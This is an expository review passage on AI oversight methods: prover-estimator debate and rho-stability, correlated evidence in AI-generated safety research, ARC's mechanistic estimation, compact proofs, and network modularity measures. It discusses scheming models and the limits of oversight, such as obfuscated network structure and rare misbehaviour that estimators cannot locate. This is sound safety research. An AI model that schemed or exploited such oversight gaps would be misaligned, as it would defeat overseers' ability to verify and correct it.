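The 2026 protocol keeps recursion but changes what each side has to do. One debater, the *prover*, splits the claims and chooses which subclaim to pursue. The other, the *estimator*, only assigns probabilities. The prover has to find a flaw in the estimator's probabilities, whereas in ordinary recursive debate the opponent has to find the flaw in the argument.

The debate has $d$ levels of splitting, and each split produces $q$ subclaims. The stakes depend on $\rho$, which measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its subclaims.

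1. The prover answers the original question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches the prover's answer, the prover receives $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$.
2. The prover calls the estimator's latest probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule determines whether the claim would be true in that case.
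4. The prover gains if the result differs from the earlier probability in the predicted direction, and loses if it differs in the opposite direction.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim to pursue, and the estimator's probability for that subclaim is the next one to be challenged. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the claims are small enough for a person to judge.
6. The prover makes a final prediction about the estimator's probability, and the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

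Counting down from $k = d$ to $k = 0$, the prover's reward in round $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{s_k\,(v_k - p_k)}{\rho^{\,k}}$$

where $p_k$ is the probability under challenge, $s_k$ is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and $v_k$ is 1 if the draw (or the judge in the last round) makes the claim true and 0 otherwise. The estimator receives the negative of whatever the prover receives. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 20%, and then gives an 85% probability that both of the subclaims it requires are true. A prover who called 20% too low will gain 0.65 of that round's stake on average.

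With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the prover can win 1/256 at the start. The stakes in the following rounds are 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1, so the human judgement at the end counts for more than everything before it combined.

In the example about primes, the estimator can determine that the number is composite, so it gives "prime" a probability near zero. Given ten intervals, it answers that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each claim has a 90% probability of being true. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't find a probability that it would gain by challenging.

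This works because the estimator can express how the subclaims depend on each other. If the claims were independent and each had a 90% probability, all ten would be true with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. That would contradict the estimator's earlier answer, and the prover could win by pointing this out. Barnes and Christiano had run into the same difficulty in their trials and addressed it by letting debaters condition each answer on the answers to earlier questions.

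### What ρ-stability means

An estimator can also be dishonest. It might give a true claim a low probability, then spread its error so thinly over the subclaims that the prover finds no large error to pursue. To prevent this, the protocol needs arguments in which small errors about the subclaims have only a limited effect on the conclusion.

Let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the $q$ subclaims, and let $M$ be the rule that combines them into an answer about the main claim. The split is *ρ-stable* if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every probability distribution over alternative lists $z'$ in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

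$$\Pr\left[\,M(z') \neq M(z)\,\right] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

This has to hold for every split the debate might reach. The definition limits only how often each answer is wrong, not how the errors coincide, so $\rho$ has to cover the worst pattern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest suitable $\rho$ equals *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity mathematicians already used to study functions with yes-or-no inputs.

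Suppose the claim is that most of twelve studies found a drug effective, and eight of them did. The majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong studies among the eight is at most $8\varepsilon$, so the probability that two or more are wrong is at most $8\varepsilon/2 = 4\varepsilon$. For example, if each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. The bound is reached when errors always come in pairs. The split is therefore ρ-stable with $\rho = 4$, and the same value holds for a two-thirds majority of any larger number of studies.

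Now suppose the claim requires all $q$ subclaims to be true, and they are. A single error then overturns the conclusion. The probability of at least one error is at most $q\varepsilon$, with equality if no two errors occur together, so $\rho = q$. With 100 subclaims and a 1% chance of error in each, the bound is 100%, so stability guarantees nothing.

The K-Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate also limits the effect of small errors, but it applies to the whole computation and treats the responses to separate human queries as independent. ρ-stability applies to each split and allows the errors to depend on each other.

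An earlier version of the 2026 paper defined stability with *conditional* probabilities (the probability of an answer given other answers), which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of its authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and changed the definition to use *marginal* probabilities (the overall probability of each answer). The two can differ greatly. Suppose ten subclaims depend on the same assumption, which has a 1% chance of being false, and are wrong exactly when it is false. Each subclaim has a 1% marginal chance of being wrong, but if one is wrong, they all are. In the protocol, the prover pursues one subclaim at a time and challenges its marginal probability, so the corrected definition limits the damage an estimator can do if it keeps every marginal error small.

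### What the protocol guarantees

*Completeness* is the guarantee for an honest prover. Suppose that, for all but a fraction $\gamma$ of questions, the prover can correctly answer the question and every subclaim that arises. Suppose also that, for all but a fraction $\gamma$, its splits are ρ-stable. Then the prover has a strategy that, on all but a fraction $2\gamma$ of questions, earns an expected payoff of at least

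$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

however powerful the estimator is. With $\rho = 4$ and depth 3, this is 1/256.

The proof shows why the stakes have to grow. Let $\varepsilon_{k+1}$ be the estimator's error on the claim under challenge in round $k$. An honest prover always pursues the subclaim on which the estimator is most wrong. Because of stability, errors of at most $\varepsilon_k$ in the subclaims can change the result for the claim by at most $\rho\,\varepsilon_k$. Compared with answering honestly, the estimator therefore gains at most

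$$-\varepsilon_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_{k+1}}{\rho^{\,k}} + \frac{\varepsilon_{d+1}}{\rho^{\,d+1}} = -\left(\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d}} - \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}\right)\varepsilon_{d+1}$$

All the intermediate terms cancel because the stakes grow by $\rho$, the same factor by which stability allows errors to grow. If $\rho > 1$, an estimator that gives a false probability for the original answer loses on average.

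*Soundness* is the protection against a dishonest prover. For every prover strategy, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

where $\eta$ can be made small by giving the estimator more computing power. With $\rho = 4$ and depth 3, a prover who is right about half of the questions gets at most 1/512 plus $\eta$. This guarantee requires neither stability nor subclaims that anyone can answer. An unstable argument therefore doesn't help a prover profit from false claims, but an honest prover who has only unstable arguments may lose even when the claim is true. Stability affects how useful the protocol is, and soundness holds without it.

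Both results concern average payoffs, so they don't guarantee that the judge reaches the right verdict in any particular debate. The soundness proof builds the estimator through a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because each step needs the true answers. It shows that a suitable estimator of limited size exists, but training might not find it. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research plans, Pfau says that a case for a model's safety would need both a theorem about what happens when training converges and evidence that it has converged.

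The size of the estimator limits how many subclaims the prover can split a claim into. In the proof, it grows in proportion to $q\,2^{3q}$, so each additional subclaim makes the estimator more than eight times as large. For the twelve studies, $2^{3q}$ is about 69 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat $q$ as a small constant, and the prover would have to split a review of hundreds of studies over several levels. It remains an open question whether a smaller estimator would suffice.

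The benefit also depends on the kind of argument. If every claim in a tree of depth 3 rests on a two-thirds majority of twelve subclaims, the tree has 1,728 claims at the bottom. An opponent who chooses branches at random has a 1 in 1,728 chance of reaching any particular one, so the guaranteed payoff of 1/256 is a much stronger signal for training. But if a proof has 1,024 steps, all of which must be right, and is split in half ten times, then $\rho = 2$ and the guaranteed payoff is $1/2^{11}$, or 1 in 2,048. That is less than the 1 in 1,024 chance of finding a single flaw by picking a step at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead submit mathematical subclaims as formal proofs for a computer to check, and use the debate protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

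### Stability compared with near-decomposability

Near-decomposability concerns how strongly the parts of a system affect each other, while $\rho$-stability concerns how strongly a conclusion depends on its parts. Either can hold without the other. If a conclusion needs a hundred unrelated facts to all be true, the parts are completely separate, but $\rho$ is 100. A majority vote among studies can have $\rho = 4$ even if all the studies come from one laboratory and share its mistakes.

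Stability somewhat resembles Simon's second proposition, that parts of different subsystems affect each other only in aggregate. The result of a majority vote depends only on the number of votes on each side, so the judge can ignore which studies supplied them. But stability doesn't require the studies to be independent, even in the short run.

Splitting an argument is easy by comparison, because any proof that someone could check in $T$ steps can be split into halves, then quarters, and so on, until only single steps remain after about $\log_2 T$ rounds. The primality example splits just as easily, even though its conclusion is false. Having separate pieces is therefore a weak requirement for these protocols, and much more depends on whether the debaters can find the errors and whether the conclusion still holds despite those they miss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether every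 form of debate needs stability.

The definitions also place no conditions on a network's internal structure. The proofs treat each debater as a function from messages to messages, and the estimator in the soundness proof uses the prover's strategy only by running it on inputs. A completely entangled network could therefore meet every condition. This suggests that, at least in theory, oversight by debate does not require internal decomposability.

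Internal structure might still affect whether a model can meet the conditions. The completeness theorem requires the prover to answer every subclaim correctly. Barnes and Christiano note that a model may reach an answer through concepts that have little in common with any argument people can follow, and may then be unable to find errors in the human version. A network whose computation divided along the same lines as the argument might do better. Internal decomposability could then help a judge who never looks inside the model, though the theorems do not address this possibility.

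### Correlated evidence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that overseers can make serious mistakes even when every piece of evidence is sound. Suppose an AI system doing safety research on its successor writes ten papers, each providing evidence that the next model is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the papers' uncertainties are independent, the combined evidence may look overwhelming. But the papers might all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and if that theory is wrong, they all lose their force.

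A reviewer who correctly estimates the uncertainty of each paper can still be far wrong about the combined risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of ten papers has a 10% chance of being misleading, and that the conclusion fails only if all ten are. If the papers are independent, the chance of this is one in 10 billion. If they all depend on one assumption and fail together, it is 10%, which is a billion times higher.

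Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI-generated research than for human research, because AI systems share weights and training data and produce more papers than people can compare. Some dependencies are also hard to detect, since a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated. If the system selected a few key papers, the evidence would be easier to combine, but people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols can't satisfactorily recombine correlated subtasks. Irving and colleagues raised a related concern in 2018. They thought debate would work perfectly when considerations simply add up, as counts of primes do, but were unsure about evidence that combines in other ways.

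Bowkis and colleagues published their argument in May 2026, and the corrected prover-estimator paper followed in July. Geoffrey Irving is an author of both. The correction answers part of the objection, because the new definition of stability allows for any correlation between errors. In the example of the ten papers, the conclusion holds unless all ten fail, so $\rho = 1$. The bound on the risk is then 10%, which is correct if all the papers share an assumption. A prover therefore can't use the stability guarantee to claim a risk of one in 10 billion.

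The drawback of this protection is that the stability bound is still 10% even if the papers really are independent, and the additional evidence does not change it. Scientists often build a strong case from many independent but individually weak results. Such a case may be correct, but ρ-stability does not account for the independence that makes it strong.

The correction also assumes that the debaters already know how to combine the subclaims. In the protocol, each subclaim has a definite yes-or-no answer, and a fixed rule $M$ turns those answers into a verdict. The safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues discuss have to turn many uncertain findings into a calibrated probability, and researchers may not know the right rule for this. A debater could add a subclaim such as "these papers share no mistaken assumption", but someone would have to judge it, and Bowkis and colleagues think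 that people make systematic errors in such judgements.

The proofs don't protect against such errors, because they define the correct answer by human judgements. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point this out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* and prove guarantees for a different setting, in which one person questions one model and sometimes makes mistakes. They don't assume that the rounds are independent, but someone has to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but also give a true claim more chances to fail. If each round has a 95% chance that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives 20 checks is only about 36%. Splitting the work further helps only if the smaller checks are more reliable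 by enough to make up for their number.

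## Proving or estimating a network's behaviour from its parts

A network's internal structure matters much more for predicting its behaviour from its weights than for the theorems about debate, which place no conditions on that structure. It matters for prediction because the amount of work depends on how many interactions the analysis has to include.

Suppose a system has $n$ components, each of which can be on or off. Checking them one at a time takes $n$ checks, checking every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$, and checking every joint setting takes $2^n$. For 40 components, that is 40, 780 and about 1.1 trillion checks. Checking every pair may still miss a dependence among three components. If A and B are independent coin flips and C is on exactly when they differ, then any two of the three look independent, although any two determine the third.

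Now suppose the 40 components form eight modules of five, and each module affects the final output only through a single on-off signal. The analyst can check the 32 settings of each of the eight modules (256 checks) and then the 256 combinations of their signals, for a total of 512 checks. This reduction depends on the narrow connections as well as the small modules. If each module passed on all five of its values, there would again be 1.1 trillion combinations.

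Weak links between the modules complicate this. Of the 780 pairs, 700 cross a boundary between modules. Suppose the analyst ignores all 700, and each one shifts a final score up or down by 0.001. A proof has to allow for all the shifts going in the same direction, so its error margin is 0.7. A heuristic estimate assumes that the shifts mostly cancel out. If their directions are independent and random, the typical total is only about 0.026.

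### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the heuristic approach. If you can estimate the probabilities of two events but know nothing about how they are related, you multiply the probabilities, and you revise the result if someone points out a dependence. The correction is the covariance:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B) + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

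Suppose one unit in a network is on for 10% of inputs and another for 20%. The default estimate is that both are on for 2% of inputs. If an analyst then finds that their correlation is 0.5, the covariance is $0.5 \times \sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.06$, and the estimate rises to 8%.

In a larger system, the analyst applies this rule at every step. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small circuit with three random input bits, whose output is on when exactly one of two AND gates is on. If all the gates were independent, each AND gate would be on with probability 3/8, and the output with probability $2 \times \tfrac{3}{8} \times \tfrac{5}{8} = 30/64$, or 47%, but the true probability is 25%. The AND gates share an input, so they are on together for two of the eight possible inputs, a probability of 2/8 rather than the 9/64 expected if they were independent. Correcting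 this one number gives $\tfrac{3}{8} + \tfrac{3}{8} - 2 \times \tfrac{2}{8} = \tfrac{2}{8}$, which matches the true probability.

Number theorists reason the same way about twin primes, which are primes that differ by two. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so if the two numbers in a pair were independent, there would be about $N/(\ln N)^2$ twin prime pairs up to $N$. Known dependencies raise this estimate by about 30%. But the same independence argument predicts infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, which is impossible because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Nobody can tell from the estimate alone whether such a dependence remains to be found.

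Christiano and colleagues note that even a valid argument can move an estimate away from the truth, and that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. This is a problem for oversight if the stronger model supplies the corrections to the estimate. They list six properties that a formal estimator should have, and know of no estimator with all six.

### Estimating a network's output without running it

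The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned this idea into algorithms for neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied networks with random weights in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. They estimated each network's average output over random inputs without running it on any input, an approach ARC calls *mechanistic estimation*.

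Their method describes the activations in each layer by their means, their covariances and higher-order *cumulants*, which capture dependencies among three or more neurons that the covariances miss. It then calculates how each layer changes these numbers. A layer of width $n$ has $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$, so a layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 65,536 covariances and about 16.8 million third-order cumulants. The basic algorithm's running time grows as $n^{K+1}$, and a more efficient version is faster by a factor of $n$ when $K$ is at least 3.

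The method works because neurons in wide random networks interact only weakly. The covariance between two different neurons is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the mean squared error of the estimate falls as $1/n^K$. At width 256 and with the same amount of computation, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 for four. With eight, they fell behind sampling once they included fourth-order cumulants.

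The method did particularly well on rare events, which ordinary benchmarks easily miss. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error of less than 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero.

Depth is a serious obstacle for these algorithms, which ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve. Phase 1 of their contest used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers then switched to wider and shallower networks to make cumulant methods more competitive. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a forum survey of published entries compiled with a language model's help, reports that the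 advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. One team in the survey found that neurons close to their switching threshold tend to switch together, and more so in deeper layers, a pattern that a method following each neuron separately can't represent.

Trained networks are harder still, because gradient descent can make specific high-order dependencies important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which dependencies to track, and updating that advice at each step of training. ARC has not yet achieved this. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes earlier experiments in which a method based on the presumption of independence beat naive sampling but lost to importance sampling, which concentrates on inputs that are more likely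 to produce the low-probability event. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* calls good estimation for trained networks challenging "even for tiny models".

ARC's plan assumes that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. In *returning to arc* (2026), ARC's executive director considers the first assumption very likely and the second less than 50% likely, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. The post points out that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematics problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

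### Pieces that cannot conspire

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that ARC's plan requires decomposing a network into pieces that are simple and also unable to coordinate. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but checking every neuron individually doesn't rule out deception, because deception lies in how the components interact. Many of ARC's algorithms try to meet this requirement by writing the estimate as a combination of terms that are uncorrelated as far as the analyst can tell.

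These terms are pieces of the analysis and need not correspond to modules in the network. ARC's approach therefore relies on a form of weak interaction, even though an engineer might find no separate parts in the network.

A network's parts can also be separate but impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite any program so that reading its code reveals no more than running it. If a network's weights concealed its structure in this way, an overseer who saw only the finished network couldn't make use of its modules. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by watching training and recording each structure as it forms.

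### Compact proofs

An overseer may want a guarantee instead of a best guess. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the network on every possible list, which takes $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, runs for lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

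A shorter proof uses an explanation of how the network works. These networks attend most to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. The proof can therefore bound how strongly attention favours larger numbers and how reliably the copying works, and use the worst case for the rest of the list. If only three numbers need to be considered at a time, the number of cases falls to 262,144. But the worst case may never occur, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the network's true accuracy.

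Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound can therefore serve as a test of how much of a network someone has explained.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies *compounding structureless errors* as a key obstacle. An explanation might replace a matrix of weights with a simple pattern, leaving a small remainder that looks like noise. Since the remainder has no known structure, a short proof has to assume that it causes the largest error its size allows. These assumed errors grow as the proof combines parts. For example, if each remainder is up to 5% as large as its pattern, the product of four matrices could be off by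 about 22% ($1.05^4 - 1$), and the product of twenty by about 165%. The true errors may largely cancel, but proving this would require calculating the remainders in detail, which makes the proof long again.

Later work applied the method to networks that learn the multiplication table of a mathematical group. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi, Drori and colleagues (2024) guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on one group, in about a third of the time it would take to check every input. Earlier explanations of such networks were too incomplete to give a useful bound. These are still very small networks on tasks with exact answers, and a threefold speedup is modest.

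### A test of whether classifiers split

To split a classifier, Lee and colleagues build one component for each category by switching off some of the network's neurons or channels, and combine the components' scores to choose an answer. The result has to meet two conditions:

- *Fidelity near the boundary:* on inputs where the original network only narrowly prefers one category, the combined components may disagree with it at most 10% of the time.
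- *Structural divergence:* the units that any two components share may make up at most half of all the units that either uses, and each component must drop at least 30% of the original units.

The experiments used a small language transformer on two tasks, and a convolutional network and a vision transformer on small photographs. Each component kept about half of the units.

| Network and task | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Meets both conditions |
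|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, encyclopedia entries in 14 categories | 5.2% | 0.36 | Yes |
| BERT-small, news articles in 4 categories | 21.3% | 0.40 | No |
| ResNet-34 (convolutional), photographs in 10 categories | Above the limit | Within the limit | No |
| DeiT-small (vision transformer), the same photographs | Above the limit | Within the limit | No |

Only one of the four combinations passed. Lee and colleagues conclude that the architecture determines whether a network splits, but the same language model passed on one task and failed on the other, so the task must matter too. They suggest that with only four categories, each component has to represent a larger share of the possible meanings. They also caution that the two datasets differ in other ways, such as vocabulary.

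A comparison with an existing pruning method shows why the test needs both conditions. On the encyclopedia entries, that method disagreed with the original near the boundary only 1% of the time, but its 14 components overlapped by 99.4%, so they were in effect the same smaller network.

Even the successful split is weak evidence of near-decomposability. Its most similar pair of components has an overlap of 0.36, which means they share about 53% of their units. This is close to chance, because two randomly chosen halves of a network have an expected overlap of about one third by the same measure. The test also doesn't measure how strongly the components interact inside the original network, which is what Simon's definition is about.

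Lee and colleagues write that splitting a network makes verification scale better, but they report no verification times, and their conclusion lists the connection with verification as future work. The saving is therefore still a prediction, and its size would depend on how quickly verification time grows with network size. Fourteen components, each half the size of the original network, contain seven times as many units in total. If verification time were proportional to size, checking them all would take seven times as long as checking the whole network. Splitting saves time only if verification time grows faster than roughly the fourth power of size ($2^{3.8} \approx 14$). The time for exact verification can grow exponentially, so the saving could be large there. The analyst would also have to verify how the components' scores combine.

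### Dense systems with short descriptions

The counting argument shows that weak interaction can make a system easy to check, but a system whose parts interact strongly can be easy to check too. For example, suppose a device sounds an alarm when more than 20 of its 40 switches are on. Whether any one switch matters depends on all the others, so the device has no separate modules. But once an analyst has confirmed that the switches are interchangeable, they need to check only the 41 possible totals instead of all 1.1 trillion settings. Symmetry also helped with the group-operation networks, whose outputs change in a regular way when their inputs do.

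Statistical regularity can have the same effect. Christiano and colleagues describe 15 balls bouncing around a frictionless pool table, all starting in the left half. Tracking the full distribution of their positions and velocities is infeasible. But if you treat the balls as independent, you can predict that after 20 seconds each is almost equally likely to be in either half. Similarly, in the random networks that ARC studies, every neuron affects every neuron in the next layer, but a wide and shallow network has so little structure that means and covariances describe its average behaviour well.

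SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, shows the limits of such descriptions. Its designers mixed the input bits as thoroughly as they could, and the presumption of independence gives a very short description of the result, which is that every output bit is on half the time. It also gives a probability of about 63% that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros, but it doesn't help find such an input. Similarly, an overseer with a good statistical description of a model might learn that it misbehaves on one input in a billion without learning which inputs those are. The overseer could then reject the model, or perhaps train it further against the estimate, but couldn't block the dangerous inputs.

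Near-decomposability is one of several properties that can make a network's behaviour possible to predict with little computation. Trained networks may have less of the statistical regularity that makes random networks predictable, because training selects particular dependencies for their effect on the output. Whether they gain separable parts in exchange is an empirical question.

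## Measures of separateness in biology and ecology

Researchers need a way to measure separateness before they can tell whether trained networks have separable parts. Biologists and ecologists have worked on this problem for decades, because cells and food webs, like trained networks, come without a designer's list of parts. Some of their measures count connections. Others test whether a part behaves the same way in isolation as it does within the system, or track how far a disturbance spreads. These measures can give conflicting results for the same system.

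### Counting links

The best-known measure is Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, defined for any set of nodes joined by links. (It is unrelated to the matrix $Q$ in the Simon–Ando theorem.) Someone proposes a division of the nodes into groups, and Q compares the share of links inside the groups with the share expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

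Here $L$ is the number of links in the network, $l_s$ is the number with both ends in group $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of link ends attached to the nodes in group $s$.

The squared term comes from a null model, a version of the network in which the groups have no effect on which nodes are linked. It is built by cutting every link in half and rejoining the halves at random, so each node keeps its number of links but has random partners. Group $s$ has a fraction $d_s/2L$ of all link ends, so the chance that both ends of a random link belong to it is about the square of that fraction.

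Take two triangles joined by a single link. There are seven links, three inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven link ends. If each triangle is a group, then

$$Q = 2\left[\frac{3}{7} - \left(\frac{7}{14}\right)^2\right] = \frac{6}{7} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.36$$

About 86% of the links lie inside the groups, compared with 50% expected by chance. Moving the node at one end of the joining link into the other group lowers Q to 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group lowers it to zero. A network's Q usually means the highest score of any division.

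Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong groups typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. One of their tests used friendships in a karate club of 34 people, which an anthropologist had recorded before a quarrel over fees split the club. The best division into two groups, based only on these friendships, scored about 0.4 and predicted which side each member would join, with at most one mistake.

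### How Q can mislead

Networks with no real groups can also score well. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied random graphs, in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link. With 200 nodes and a 2% chance, there are about 400 links. Seven groups chosen in advance would contain about eight links each, but a search for the best division typically finds seven groups with about 36 each. That puts 63% of the links inside groups against 14% expected, so Q is about 0.49. There are so many ways to divide 200 nodes that some division will, by chance, have far more links inside its groups than expected. Their formula gives an even higher Q, 0.98, for a chain of 10,000 nodes in which each node is linked only to its two neighbours, although no place to cut the chain is better than any other.

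A score therefore means little without a comparison to the best score of similar random networks. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, warn against the easier comparison with random divisions of the same network. Those score below zero on average, so almost any division a search finds will look impressive. They also review proofs that the best score of a random graph falls as its nodes gain links. For large graphs with an average of $k$ links per node, it is almost always below $3.06/\sqrt{k}$. With 1,000 links per node, this bound is just under 0.1, so a Q of 0.2 would be notable in a network that dense but not in a sparse one.

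Q can also miss small modules. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, describe 30 groups of five nodes arranged in a ring. Every node is linked to the other four in its group, and a single link joins each group to the next. The obvious division into 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.888. Each group has 22 of the network's 660 link ends, so the null model expects $22^2/660 \approx 0.73$ links between any two groups. Neighbouring groups have one, which is more than expected, so merging them raises the score. In general, two modules joined by one link can be merged in this way if each has fewer than about $\sqrt{L/2}$ internal links, where $L$ is the number of links in the network. For a million links, this threshold is about 700.

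Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, found that some weighted networks escape this limit. If each group spreads the same total weight thinly over all the other groups, no pair looks unusually close. Neural networks may escape it too, since small weights connect most neurons in one layer to most in the next.

Very different divisions of a network can score almost the same, which Good and colleagues consider the most serious problem. In a network of 20 equal modules with few links between them, merging any two lowers Q by at most 0.005. There are at least $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, ways to combine connected modules, and many of these score close to the maximum. The problem gets worse as a network becomes more modular. In the metabolic network of the bacterium that causes syphilis, with 482 nodes and 1,223 links, high-scoring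 divisions differed even in their largest modules, and the two largest accounted for almost half of the difference between divisions. An overseer who assigned one inspector to each module could therefore end up dividing the work very differently after each run of the search.

The maximum Q also tends to rise with the size of a network and the number of its modules, so Good and colleagues advise against comparing scores across networks. According to McDiarmid and Skerman, deleting one link can change which division is best, but it changes Q by less than $2/L$.

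### What biologists mean by a module

Modules are common in biology. In *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, Lorenz, Jeng and Deem (2012) list proteins made of nearly independent pieces, groups of genes that cells regulate together, and modules at every scale of metabolic networks. Usefulness need not explain these modules. In one model they review, genes duplicate at random and the copies then diverge, which produces a modular structure similar to the yeast protein network's. They also believe that less modular designs could perform most biological functions better. If the same is true of neural networks, training for performance alone gives no strong reason to expect modules.

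The word "module" has several meanings in this literature. Q is used to find modules defined by connection. A module defined by variation is a set of traits that vary together across individuals or species. In most mammals, for instance, the lengths of corresponding bones in the front and hind limbs are correlated, but bats lost this correlation as their front limbs became wings. A module defined by function is a set of parts that do a job together, such as digesting food.

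Wimsatt argued that such divisions can cut across each other, and *Varieties of Modules* (Winther, 2001) gives examples. The heart and the eye are separate structures in an adult vertebrate, but the embryonic tissue that becomes the heart also helps trigger the formation of the eye. Two species of sea urchin have almost identical adult bodies but develop very differently. This suggests that researchers cannot infer how a neural network's abilities interact during training from the modules of the finished network. Retraining one ability could affect another even if the two use separate parts of the finished network.

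### Parts that change when connected

In *Modular cell biology* (2008), Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag ask whether a part that works when tested alone still works after it is connected to something else. Their simplest example is a water tank with an outlet pipe. Connecting a second tank to the pipe changes the pressure at the outlet, because the water in the second tank pushes back. They call this effect of a downstream part on an upstream one *retroactivity*.

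In a cell, the effect arises because signals are physical molecules. Suppose a gene produces a protein at rate $k$, and the cell breaks down a fraction $\delta$ of the free protein per unit of time. If $X$ is the concentration of free protein, then

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = k - \delta X$$

The protein's job is to switch on a second gene by binding to sites on its DNA. Connecting this gene adds two terms:

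$$\frac{dX}{dt} = k - \delta X + k_{\text{off}}\,C - k_{\text{on}}\,(p - C)\,X$$

Here $p$ is the concentration of binding sites, $C$ is the concentration of occupied sites, and $k_{\text{on}}$ and $k_{\text{off}}$ are the rate constants for the protein's binding and unbinding. The new terms are the retroactivity, and they would be absent from a test of the first gene alone.

If binding is fast and bound protein does not break down, the equation simplifies to

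$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \frac{k - \delta X}{1 + pK/(K+X)^2}, \qquad K = \frac{k_{\text{off}}}{k_{\text{on}}}$$

With $K = 1$, $X = 1$ and $p = 4$, the denominator is 2, so the free protein responds half as fast as it did alone. With $p = 40$, it responds one-eleventh as fast. *Fan-out in gene regulatory networks* describes a scale for this slowdown from 0 (no effect) to 1, on which these two cases score 0.5 and 0.91. The slowdown is large when binding sites are plentiful relative to the protein or bind it tightly.

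The final concentration is $k/\delta$ however many binding sites there are, so a biologist who measures only after the system settles would conclude that the connection makes no difference. But timing matters in many systems, such as a genetic clock whose protein levels rise and fall. Using one of the clock's proteins to drive other genes can disrupt the clock. *Comparison between Effects of Retroactivity and Resource Competition* reports an experiment with an artificial genetic oscillator and a reporter gene, which biologists add to make a circuit's activity visible. Changing the number of binding sites in the reporter altered the circuit's dynamics.

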